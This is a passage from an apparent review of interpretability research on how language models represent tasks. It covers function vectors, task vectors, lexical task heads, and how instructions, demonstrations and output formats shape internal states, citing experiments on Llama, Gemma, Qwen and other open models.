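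Todd and colleagues tested whether the vectors work simply by making a fixed set of words more likely. That would hardly work for antonyms, because each word has a different opposite, but it might work for capitals. They built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words as the originals. For antonyms, these words included "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate". The substitute produced the right antonym 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original vector. For capitals, it was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.2%, probably because making the names of capital cities more likely helps with that task.

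The real vectors also lost most of their effect when the researchers added them in late layers. This suggests that a vector triggers computation in the layers that follow, rather than adding the answer directly.

The task words that appear in vocabulary projections may come partly from a source other than the function vector heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies "lexical" task representations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds that the heads that generate them barely overlap with the top 20 function vector heads.

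Function vectors can sometimes be added together to make new tasks. To get the capital of the last country in a list, Todd and colleagues computed

(copy the last item) + (capital of the first item) − (copy the first item)

The sum worked for 60% of lists, compared with 32% when GPT-J was given ten demonstrations. The same sum for antonyms worked for only 7%, compared with 25% with demonstrations.

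### What the antonym vector is made of

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (2025), Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyse task vectors, mainly in Gemma 1 2B. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few "features", which are directions from a large learned set. Feeding a task vector directly into the autoencoder gave a cluttered mix of features, so they adjusted the mix to use as few features as possible while preserving the vector's effect on the task.

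For antonyms, this process isolated a feature that is active on the word "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In few-shot prompts, features of this kind are active mostly on the arrows, where the model is about to answer. A second group of features is active almost only on the demonstrated answers and seems to detect which task the examples demonstrate. Disabling these features made the matching features on the arrow much weaker for most tasks.

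The antonym feature is active in ordinary text with no arrows or demonstrations, so the model evidently learned it from such text. A few-shot prompt then triggers it in a new context. This is some of the best evidence that the demonstrations bring out a latent behaviour.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how several demonstrations come to produce a single vector. They blocked parts of the model's attention to get a separate function vector vᵢ for each example, then compared the vector for the whole prompt with a weighted sum:

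v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

In Gemma 2 2B, the main model studied, the sum closely matched the full vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means an identical direction. The sum also restored most of the full vector's effect on the model's answers.

When some examples fitted two rules and others fitted only one, the function vector heads paid more attention to the unambiguous examples. Letting the examples interact strengthened this effect. Tokyo and Santiago, for instance, would be ambiguous examples of capitals because they are also their countries' largest cities, while Canberra would be unambiguous. A single vector can therefore reflect some weighing of the evidence, with some examples contributing more than others.

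### Removing the heads from a working prompt

Adding a vector tests only whether it is sufficient to reproduce the prompt's effect. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tests whether the heads that supply the vector are also necessary, by disabling them while the model processes prompts that normally work. It compares these function vector heads with induction heads, which were then the leading explanation for in-context learning.

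An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "hot → cold" appeared earlier in the prompt, such heads could help the model complete a second "hot →". But this kind of copying can't supply a word's antonym unless the prompt has already paired the two.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 open models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each, they took the 2% of heads that scored highest as induction heads and the 2% that scored highest as function vector heads. The two sets didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the typical function vector head still scored higher as an induction head than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the best induction heads could therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors, and any damage might come from losing those.

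They avoided this by sparing the top 2% of one kind when they removed heads of the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average across tasks, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed performance about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads did serious harm, and the gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

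Earlier researchers often instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more for that measure in models above 345 million parameters. But that measure has little to do with whether a model can infer a task from ten example pairs, so the older and newer results are compatible.

These experiments show that few-shot performance depends on the heads as a group, but those heads may contribute more than the vector. Not all heads that respond to the demonstrated labels help. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested three Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on artificial rules for labelling pairs of numbers as A or B. Some candidate function vector heads consistently pushed the model towards the wrong label, and disabling them improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations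 of model and rule type.

These models were weak at the tasks. The largest improvement was from 54.6% to 61.4% accuracy on a two-way choice. In a further test, a group of heads that had pushed the model away from the right answer on one of the rule tasks pushed it towards the right answer on antonyms, so a head's role depends on the task. Which heads go into a function vector also depends on how researchers choose them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), for example, ranks heads by how much their output on a task's prompts differs from their output on ordinary text.

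### When the state forms within a prompt

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters do not gradually build up a task vector and carry it from token to token. Their prompts marked each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:", so the same few tokens recurred throughout. At each of these tokens, they tested whether a simple classifier could identify the task from the hidden state, and whether transplanting that state into a prompt without demonstrations could restore the task.

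Once the prompt had given at least one complete example, the classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens. Accuracy stayed high even among tasks that shared their words, though vocabulary could explain part of the success, since a prompt full of country names is easy to recognise. On most tasks, however, the transplant worked only with the state at the colon after "A", just before the answer, and the states at the other tokens restored almost nothing.

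So a hidden state can contain information about a task without making the model perform that task when the state is moved to another prompt. Detecting "antonyms" with a classifier at some point in a prompt does not show that the hidden state there would make the model produce antonyms elsewhere.

Vectors taken from the state at the colon also restored more accuracy when the prompt contained more examples. This held for 12 of 14 simple tasks, including antonyms, and the gain roughly matched the model's own improvement. The two exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples, the models counted much better, but the vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three sizes of Gemma. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a state at one token may not hold or be able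 to restart. The same two tasks were hard to transfer in Qwen3 models.

In some prompts with longer answers, the model also had to apply different operations to successive words, such as giving an antonym first and then performing another task. The vector taken from the colon brought out only the first operation. States for the later operations formed at the commas before their answers, but transplanting the states at the commas alone did not fully restore those operations either. For some tasks that applied one operation throughout, a single vector supported several words of output.

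The antonym vector from such a combined prompt also differed slightly from the one for antonyms alone, although both led to the same first answer. Li and colleagues mostly transplanted the state of one token at one layer, so methods that restore several states at once may do better on all these tasks.

### How task vectors emerge in training

Training rewards a language model for predicting text and doesn't directly require it to form task vectors. Yin and Steinhardt traced their development through saved versions of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept growing stronger until the end of training. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and gradually changed, but no function vector heads became induction heads.

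The researchers favour the explanation that copying is a stepping stone to a more abstract mechanism. They also considered whether these heads combine copying with something else, but that fits poorly with the harm done by removing function vector heads that are weak at induction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before the function vector heads did, so a model early in training can have some few-shot ability without strong function vectors.

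A hidden state that encodes a task affects the output only if later layers respond to it. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on four families of regression problems and found that the encoding and the later layers' response to it developed together. At first, the hidden states for the four families overlapped. When those for one family separated from the rest, the error on that family dropped abruptly, and the model switched to a method suited to it. By the end of training, injecting the average state of the wrong family greatly increased the error.

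*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for transformers that learned to predict sequences with different transition rules. The states for different rules moved further apart over training, and replacing one rule's state with another's made the model's predictions follow the second rule.

Han and colleagues found that in OLMo-7B, a full-sized language model, the separation of task states and few-shot accuracy both rose more gradually. The separation also varied between tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was given pairs of binary numbers and the result of a logical operation, the states for AND and OR formed clear clusters, while those for the rarer operations XOR and XNOR overlapped with the states for random answers. Injecting the average state for a task improved accuracy by up to about 14% for the clearly separated tasks, but only about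 2% for the overlapping ones. The researchers suggest that models better encode tasks that appear often in training. This fits the idea of selection, because a prompt can hardly pick out a task that the model does not distinguish from others.

Models that learn in context do not always form task vectors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems. In a three-layer model for linear regression, transplanting a state reduced the error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. But this depended on the layout of the training prompts. They found no sign of a task vector when they placed an extra token, like the arrow, between each input and output.

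An eight-layer model learned the tasks from demonstrations but did almost no better than chance with a transplanted state, apparently because its task information was spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for answering correctly from a single transplanted state, and the transplant worked nearly as well as the demonstrations. A model that performs a task well from a prompt may therefore still lack a compact state for it, so whether it has one must be tested.

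### Consequences for the middle and strong claims

These results support the middle claim for many short, familiar tasks in open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. A prompt of demonstrations produces an internal state that, when moved to another context, makes the model perform the task on new inputs. The support is much weaker for counting and for chains of different tasks, where one state at one token recovers only part of the prompt's effect.

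The antonym vector came from prompts with a handful of word pairs, yet it works for words that were not among them. The demonstrations couldn't have supplied those opposites, so the model must have learned them in training. The vector's size alone would not show that it selects a function, because a vector could in principle hold a table of answers. A hidden state in LLaMA 7B consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 65,000 bits at 16 bits each, while 1,000 arbitrary one-token answers take only 17,000 bits to write out.

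The strong claim remains open because all these vectors came from prompts that reveal the task. "Hot → cold, big → small" doesn't contain the word "antonym", but a reader can infer the task from the examples. Other vectors came from written instructions, which state the task outright. GPT-J did produce antonyms in the synonym sentence, contrary to the plain meaning of the text, but only because the researchers had inserted a vector.

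A test of the strong claim would need to start with an opaque cue, such as one of *AutoPrompt*'s stranger strings. If a state taken from that cue made the model perform the same task on new inputs in another prompt, the cue would have set a compact state without describing the behaviour. The cue might instead work in another way, as Kervadec and colleagues' comparison of machine-made and human prompts suggests.

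## How does selection differ from following an instruction?

The antonym vectors in the previous section came mostly from demonstrations, but people more often tell a model what to do. If "Give the opposite of this word" sets the same internal state as "hot → cold, big → small", an instruction is another way to select a learned function. The model might instead process instructions through a separate mechanism. Two research groups tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results seem to conflict.

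### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson and colleagues adapted the function vector method, which finds the attention heads that best restore a task in a prompt that lacks it. To get many instructions for each task, they first showed a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, some input-output pairs and had it write instructions for the task it inferred. One set of instructions was limited to 16 tokens each, and the other had no length limit. Short instructions for antonyms included "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". For each task, the researchers kept the five instructions that worked best on the model they were studying.

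The method also needs a broken prompt, and an instruction has no labels to shuffle. They therefore replaced the whole instruction with text of about the same length that the model considered about equally probable. For "Create an opposing term", the replacements included:

- a string of tokens sampled from the model, such as "cabbage(path_info ===";
- a fragment of Wikipedia text, such as "The adult cattle egret";
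- an instruction for another task, such as "Change to past state".

Of these replacements, the instruction to use the past tense is more informative than the fragment about egrets because it still indicates that there is a task to do. But all three led to similar sets of heads, so the researchers averaged the scores.

Davidson and colleagues then built each vector from the 20 highest-scoring heads and added it to prompts that contained only the query. Across about 50 tasks, accuracy rose from under 20% to over 50% in the best models. The written instructions gave 83% and 85% accuracy in the two instruction-tuned models at the centre of the study, so the vectors captured much but not all of their effect. This still surprised the researchers, because they had expected such varied wordings to produce a more diffuse representation.

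Instructions and demonstrations evidently use some of the same attention heads, but most of the top heads are specific to one kind of prompt. The two lists of top 20 heads had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. By chance, two sets of 20 would share only about 0.6 and 0.4 heads on average, since the smaller models have 672 heads and the larger ones 1,024.

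In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Llama 3 models by another method. They fitted an adjustable gate to every head to find which heads help with a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. They concluded that instruction following and in-context learning "rely on separable mechanisms". They also found that a model contains several small sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on the others. A list of top heads may therefore be only one of several sufficient sets.

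Davidson and colleagues also tested each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives the right answer when they restored a single head's normal output on a broken prompt.

| How the 20 heads were chosen | Broken demonstration prompts | Broken instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
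| From instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The best instruction heads have less than half the effect of the best demonstration heads, which suggests that the model spreads an instructed task over more components. Davidson and colleagues also report that the instruction heads help more with demonstrations (0.37) than the demonstration heads help with instructions (0.19). They infer that instruction following relies on heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations, and that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability.

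That inference depends on how one measures the effect, because the top heads have larger effects in demonstration prompts than in instruction prompts. Relative to the effect of the best heads for each kind of prompt, the values are 25% for demonstrations (0.37 of 1.47) and 28% for instructions (0.19 of 0.67), so the asymmetry disappears. In the other three main models, it reverses.

Another test supports the asymmetry more directly. The researchers built mixed vectors by combining the heads from one kind of prompt with those heads' average outputs from the other. Instruction heads with demonstration outputs usually lost less accuracy than the opposite mixture. But the two mixtures differ in both heads and outputs, so the result may reflect a stronger signal in the outputs recorded from demonstrations.

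Adding an ordinary instruction vector and an ordinary demonstration vector together worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the benefit came from a stronger intervention. This weakens the evidence that the two vectors carry different information. Combining two different vectors had a clearer advantage when the researchers used the best layer for each model instead of a fixed one.

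### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* looks for what instructions and examples have in common as prompts. The researchers converted each attention head's output at the last token into the vocabulary words it most favoured. In some heads, these words described the task rather than the answer. One head in layer 13 gave "opposite" and "reverse" for "The antonym of push is", and gave the same words for "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push:". With examples of plurals, the same head gave "multiple".

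The researchers call these lexical task heads. A head counts as one on a given prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task. It counts as one for a prompting style, such as instructions, if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. The researchers considered only prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical heads.

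This rule is lenient and depends on the researchers' choice of words. As a check, they had three other language models write the word lists, and found comparable heads with those lists. But a head may produce "cities" just because the upcoming answer is a city, without representing the task of naming a capital. The researchers had to transplant the heads' outputs to find out whether those outputs can set the task.

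They averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, so that no particular answer dominated, scaled them up, and inserted them into a prompt containing only the query, such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from demonstrations or from any of several differently worded instructions. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks share some of these heads. So the outputs carry information about the specific task. Across 17 tasks, inserting the outputs recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, so these heads account for little of the effect on some tasks.

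A coding test shows why the scaling factor matters. The researchers gave the model programming problems set up in JavaScript and strengthened the heads associated with "Python". At a moderate setting, the model wrote Python 90% of the time. In one published example, the Python was inside comments in a JavaScript function, where it would not run. At a higher setting, the model only repeated the word "Python". The heads' output therefore seems to promote the name of the task as well as the task itself.

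### Why both results can hold

The two findings are mostly about different heads, which the researchers chose by different criteria. The function vector method ranks heads by their average effect on the answer across tasks, regardless of whether their output is readable. The lexical method first selects heads with readable output, then tests their effect. A model could easily contain some heads whose output names the task for any kind of prompt and others that respond to a particular kind.

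The broken prompts may also exaggerate the difference between instructions and demonstrations. Shuffling the labels in a capital-city prompt leaves a list of city names, so a head that produces "cities" may still be active. Restoring its normal output would then change little, so the head would get a low score. Replacing an instruction with a phrase about egrets removes any mention of cities, so the same head could score well. The cut-off may exaggerate the difference too, since a head ranked 5th for demonstrations and 21st for instructions counts as not shared.

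Even entirely different heads could produce a similar state, because later layers receive only the sum of their outputs. Transplanting the whole hidden state is therefore one way to look for a common state. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) uses this method on three models that accept both text and images. The six tasks included naming a country's capital and giving the term for an animal's young.

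Researchers took the hidden state from a prompt with five text examples and transplanted it into a run where the query was an image. Idefics2, the best of the three models, then answered correctly 51% of the time. When they placed the same text examples before the image instead, it answered correctly 18% of the time, little better than the 14% from always giving the most common answer in the examples. The transplant also outperformed the examples in the other two models, 32% to 18% and 31% to 9%. The state must therefore represent the task in a form that also works for images.

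In Idefics2, a vector from one written instruction worked as well as a vector from five text examples. The vectors from text and image examples also clustered by task, and for several tasks both kinds decoded to the same words, such as "currency" or "species". This is good evidence that different prompts can produce states with the same function. The states are probably not identical, though, because averaging the instruction vector with the example vector improved on the example vector by 18%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task more generally while the examples clarify the output format.

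A state taken from an instruction can also override a task written in the prompt. In one experiment, the prompt asked a question about an image, and the researchers injected a vector made from a different question. The model tried to answer the injected question 36% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 9% when the second question was instead placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). In creative tasks, such as inventing a book title when the prompt asked for a character's name, the figures were 65% with the injected vector and 6% with the system prompt.

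### Why one wording works and another fails

The lexical task heads may also explain prompt sensitivity. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same set of antonyms could differ fourfold depending on the prompt. The poor prompts may have made the model represent the wrong task, or they may have activated the right representation too weakly.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* finds that prompts leading to correct answers tended to activate more of a task's lexical heads, and to activate them more strongly, than prompts that failed. Adding demonstrations had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy across different numbers of demonstrations correlated positively with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

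This correlation could arise if some other part of the model improved both the heads' activity and the answers. To test this, the researchers took prompts that had failed and replaced the lexical heads' output with a strengthened average from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. It also affected a separate group of "retrieval heads", whose output decodes to the answer. As the researchers strengthened the lexical heads, more retrieval heads produced the right answer.

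For example, one task was to name the company that made a product. For the Bluesmobile, a car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, the right answer was "Dodge", but the model sometimes gave the film's title. The researchers think the model follows the strongest association when the task signal is weak, and that a stronger signal directs it to the kind of association the task requires.

Other failures seem to come from competition between tasks. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", North Korea is both the producer and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6, a missile. The model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the lexical heads for naming a producer and strengthened those for naming a country.

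The clearest case involves lists of two numbers. After the examples [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, the model chose the even number in new lists 94% of the time. When the second example was changed to [4, 3] → 4, both examples also fit the rule "choose the first number", and the score fell to 0%. This was not really a mistake, because the examples supported both rules, as Tokyo and Santiago did in the capital-city prompt. The internal evidence is weaker in this case, because the heads for choosing even numbers decoded to words such as "pair" and "two", which only loosely describe the rule.

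This account explains how wording can affect accuracy. It doesn't predict which wordings will activate the heads strongly, so people still need to try several prompts.

### Where in the prompt an instruction takes effect

An instruction might change how a model processes its input, or only how it uses the result. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a situation is plausible. They tested models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

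Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the correct judgement from the model's hidden states. One set used the states at the tokens of the text being judged, and another used those at the answer tokens. They then compared three prompts: one with the instruction before the text, one with the instruction after it, and one with four labelled examples and no instruction.

The classifiers' accuracy varied between prompts by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the text and by up to ±2.2 points at the answer. Accuracy at the answer had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the model's own performance, compared with −0.15 at the text. The model apparently worked out much the same information about a sentence whatever the prompt, and the prompt mainly affected how it used that information.

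These models read from left to right, so they process the text before seeing the instruction when the text comes first. Average accuracy was about 63% in that order, compared with 66% when the instruction came first, so knowing the task while reading the text seems to help only a little.

Waldis and colleagues also blocked information from leaving the instruction. Accuracy fell by only 4 points when that information could not reach the text, but by 58 points when it could not reach anything later in the prompt or answer.

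This second result is weaker evidence about the judgement than it seems. A fall of 58 points from 66% leaves about 8%, far below the 50% that a model would get by guessing "yes" or "no". The model must therefore have mostly stopped giving either answer. The classifiers' accuracy at the answer fell by only 3 points, so most of the information about the correct judgement remained. The instruction's largest effect in this test was probably on the output format. Waldis and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper limit on the effect they wanted to measure.

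They argue that prompt sensitivity mainly arises when the model produces its answer. This fits the findings on lexical task heads, which the researchers measured at the last token before the answer, and the finding that transplantable states tend to form just before the answer in few-shot prompts. But judging a sentence with a one-word answer is a special case. An instruction to summarise a report or find an error in a proof might have more influence on how the model processes the text, and these experiments did not include such tasks.

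### Is an instruction just a more explicit cue?

The main reason to treat instruction following as a separate process is that it depends more on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Davidson and colleagues found that demonstration vectors worked in models with and without this training, but instruction vectors were much more effective after it. In OLMo 2 7B, which its developers released at several stages of training, instruction vectors improved after the model trained on example responses and again after it trained on people's preferences between responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

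But post-training doesn't seem to create the functions that instructions select. The researchers took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to their base models. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same vectors achieved in the post-trained versions. These base models could already respond to the vectors, even though instructions alone had not led them to form equally effective ones. In the Llama 3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative.

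The base version of OLMo 2 could already follow the written instructions. It answered correctly 82% of the time with them, compared with 84% after training on example responses, so the increase in the vector's effect was not mainly due to the model learning to do the tasks. Post-training may have concentrated an instruction's effect in fewer heads, or made it easier to reproduce at the last token.

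The other studies support the same conclusion. Base models usually have fewer lexical task heads than post-trained models, but the heads are in many of the same places and have a comparable effect on the answer. Waldis and colleagues found that post-training added a lot of task information at the answer but changed the states at the text very little.

For short instructions and familiar tasks, following an instruction is therefore best understood as selection by a more explicit cue. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a few examples of the task activate the same learned ability, partly through different attention heads. A weaker form of the middle claim thus also holds for instructions, at least in open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters. A compact internal state can reproduce much of an instruction's effect, but there is no evidence that every prompt for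 a task produces exactly the same state.

How explicit the cue is still matters. When the examples fit two rules, an instruction can say which one to follow, such as naming the capital rather than the largest city, or choosing the even number rather than the first. An instruction can also describe a procedure that the model has probably never encountered, such as naming a country's currency if the country's name begins with E and its capital otherwise. To follow that instruction, the model would have to combine several known operations as the prompt describes.

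The closest experiments to this used two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Strengthening the lexical heads for both "country" and "capital" recovered 12–50% of performance on three such tasks. Each is a fixed chain of two familiar relations, so the results do not show how a model would carry out the rule about countries beginning with E.

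## Does the internal state carry a class of responses or an output format?

The same antonym rule can produce answers in different formats. The opposite of "hot" is "cold" in an English prompt, the opposite of "chaud" is "froid" in a French one, and the right answer to a multiple-choice question may be just "(d)". If a prompt selects a class of responses, the internal state should be much the same in all three cases. If the state changes with the format, the vectors in the earlier experiments may encode something narrower, such as "give the opposite as one English word".

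Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) ran the most direct test, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They chose seven concepts, each a relation between an input and an output: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. They put each concept into three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. In one multiple-choice example, the input is "unveil", the options are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", and the response is "(d)". They ran 50 prompts for each pairing of concept and format, 1,050 in total, on Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

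### Two ways to choose the heads

The researchers scored every attention head twice. One score is the average indirect effect (AIE). If CIE is Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect on a single broken prompt p̃, the score for head a is

AIE(a) = mean over datasets d [ mean over broken prompts p̃ in d of CIE(a | p̃) ]

where a dataset is one concept in one format. All three formats therefore contribute to the score.

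The other score comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), a technique from neuroscience that describes a representation by how similar it is for different inputs. For every pair of prompts i and j, the researchers computed the cosine similarity of the head's outputs, Sᵢⱼ = cos(vᵢ, vⱼ). They compared these values with an ideal table D, in which Dᵢⱼ is 1 if the two prompts illustrate the same concept and 0 if they don't:

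RSA(a) = ρ(S, D)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs, of which there are about 550,000. An open-ended antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt count as a match, while an antonym prompt and a synonym prompt in the same format do not. A head gets a high score only if its output depends more on the concept than on the format.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest AIE. Opiełka and colleagues use the term "concept vector" for the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest RSA score.

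### Function vectors follow the format

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same concept had a cosine similarity close to 0 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had a mean similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, but those from the same type of question still had a mean similarity of 0.55, so they retain some information about format.

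The two methods also ranked different heads highest. In all four models, the top five heads by one score included none of the top five by the other. Longer lists overlapped more. The two top-100 lists shared 28 heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 6 in the 70B model, in each case about three times as many as expected by chance.

Changing a prompt's language seems to affect the internal state less than changing its question type. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers, function vectors from open-ended prompts still grouped by concept across languages. The grouping broke down only for multiple-choice prompts.

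One possible reason is that the model has to output a letter in these prompts and a word in the others. To test this, the researchers tried multiple-choice prompts whose answer was the word itself, and the function vectors still clustered by format. But multiple-choice prompts differ from the others in more than layout, because the model has to read and compare the options. The 2025 study found that function vector heads were most sensitive to whether the answer had to be taken from the prompt or generated. Some of what the researchers call a difference in format may therefore be a difference in procedure.

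Near-orthogonality also doesn't prove that the vectors have nothing in common. Suppose that a function vector is the sum of a format part f and a concept part c, at right angles to each other:

v = f + c

If the format part f makes up 90% of the vector's squared length and the concept part c makes up 10%, two different concepts in the same format have a similarity of 0.90, while the same concept in two unrelated formats has a similarity of only 0.10. This comparison could therefore easily miss a small shared part. Opiełka and colleagues separately examined three heads that ranked in the top ten for every format. Within multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by concept, but they were again nearly orthogonal to the outputs for open-ended prompts. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a more sensitive test.

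### Three vectors for the opposite of "salty"

To test how each vector affects the output, the researchers mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt, such as English antonyms and English-to-French translations, and ended with a new word. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave "sa", the start of the French "salé", a probability of 49%, and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector taken from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows the largest changes, in percentage points.

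| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French prompts | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", both possible opposites of "salé". So the function vector from French prompts carried both the antonym relation and the language. The bracket is harder to interpret because in a multiple-choice answer such as "(d)", the rule affects only the letter after the bracket. A vector that meant "antonym, in multiple-choice form" would first raise the bracket's probability, so this result doesn't show that the concept was missing.

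In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. The vector seems to carry something like "answer in the foreign language", while the prompt being answered determines which language.

Concept vectors behaved differently in a reversed version of the test, which mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). They strengthened the antonym rule, while the prompt still determined the output language.

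### Why concept vectors steer less

Concept vectors work across formats, but they usually gave a smaller gain than function vectors taken from the same format as the test prompt. When the prompt contained only a query, concept vectors did almost nothing. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector can start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. Unlike concept heads, the lexical task heads, whose outputs name the task, can raise accuracy on a query without examples.

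The researchers also checked whether their method favoured format-specific heads, since it normally copies a head's output between prompts of the same format. They repeated the procedure in Llama 3.1 70B for all six combinations of different source and target formats. In every combination, the five most effective heads included at least one top function vector head and no top concept heads.

Function vector heads hold some task information that works in another format, even if the vectors point in different directions. Copying one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into broken open-ended prompts in English raised the probability of the right answer by as much as 0.23, and copying from French prompts raised it by up to 0.41. In the other direction, from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts, the best head added only 0.01 or 0.02. It's less clear why the information doesn't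 help the model choose a letter.

What concept heads contribute in normal use is also unclear. In the 2025 study, a concept vector could represent the right concept even when the model then answered incorrectly. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the task for function vector heads to carry out, or form a backup mechanism that the model rarely needs.

A later experiment suggests that concept heads do contribute to a model's answers. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters incomplete patterns, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which should continue with "risk". They then disabled heads in order of their score. Removing concept heads lowered average accuracy by up to 20.7 points more than removing random heads, compared with 42.6 points for function vector heads.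 However, the effect for concept heads peaked only after almost a fifth of all heads had been removed. Sets that large may share many heads with the function vector set, and those shared heads could account for some of the lost accuracy.

Other evidence makes the distinction between causal and abstract heads less clear. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that help solve abstract patterns. Their outputs mostly reflect a symbol's role, with some trace of the particular token. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, studied prompts that ask for the word matching a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". They found that the model's predictions depended on a set of directions in the hidden state whose internal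 structure stayed stable across different sets of demonstrations. But they did not vary the type of question, the change that separated the function vectors.

### Translation as a rule plus a language

Translation is a useful case because its rule, keeping the meaning of the input, is easy to tell apart from the language the output has to be in. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each by corrupting few-shot prompts. In some prompts, they translated the examples correctly but into a mixture of languages. In others, they kept the right language but replaced the translations with unrelated sentences.

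The heads that repaired the two kinds of damage were mostly different. Of the heads that ranked in the top 5% for either kind, only 13% did so for both. The researchers then gave Gemma 3 12B a sentence with no instruction or examples, and added the average outputs of about 1% of each kind of head while the model processed it. The model translated about as well as it did with an instruction, but adding the outputs of only one kind of head was not enough. Meaning vectors from one language pair also worked with the language vector from another, except with languages such as Wolof that the model handles poorly.

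*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that changing a small set of features in the last layers can replace one output language with another. So a model can keep the language of an answer fairly separate from its content.

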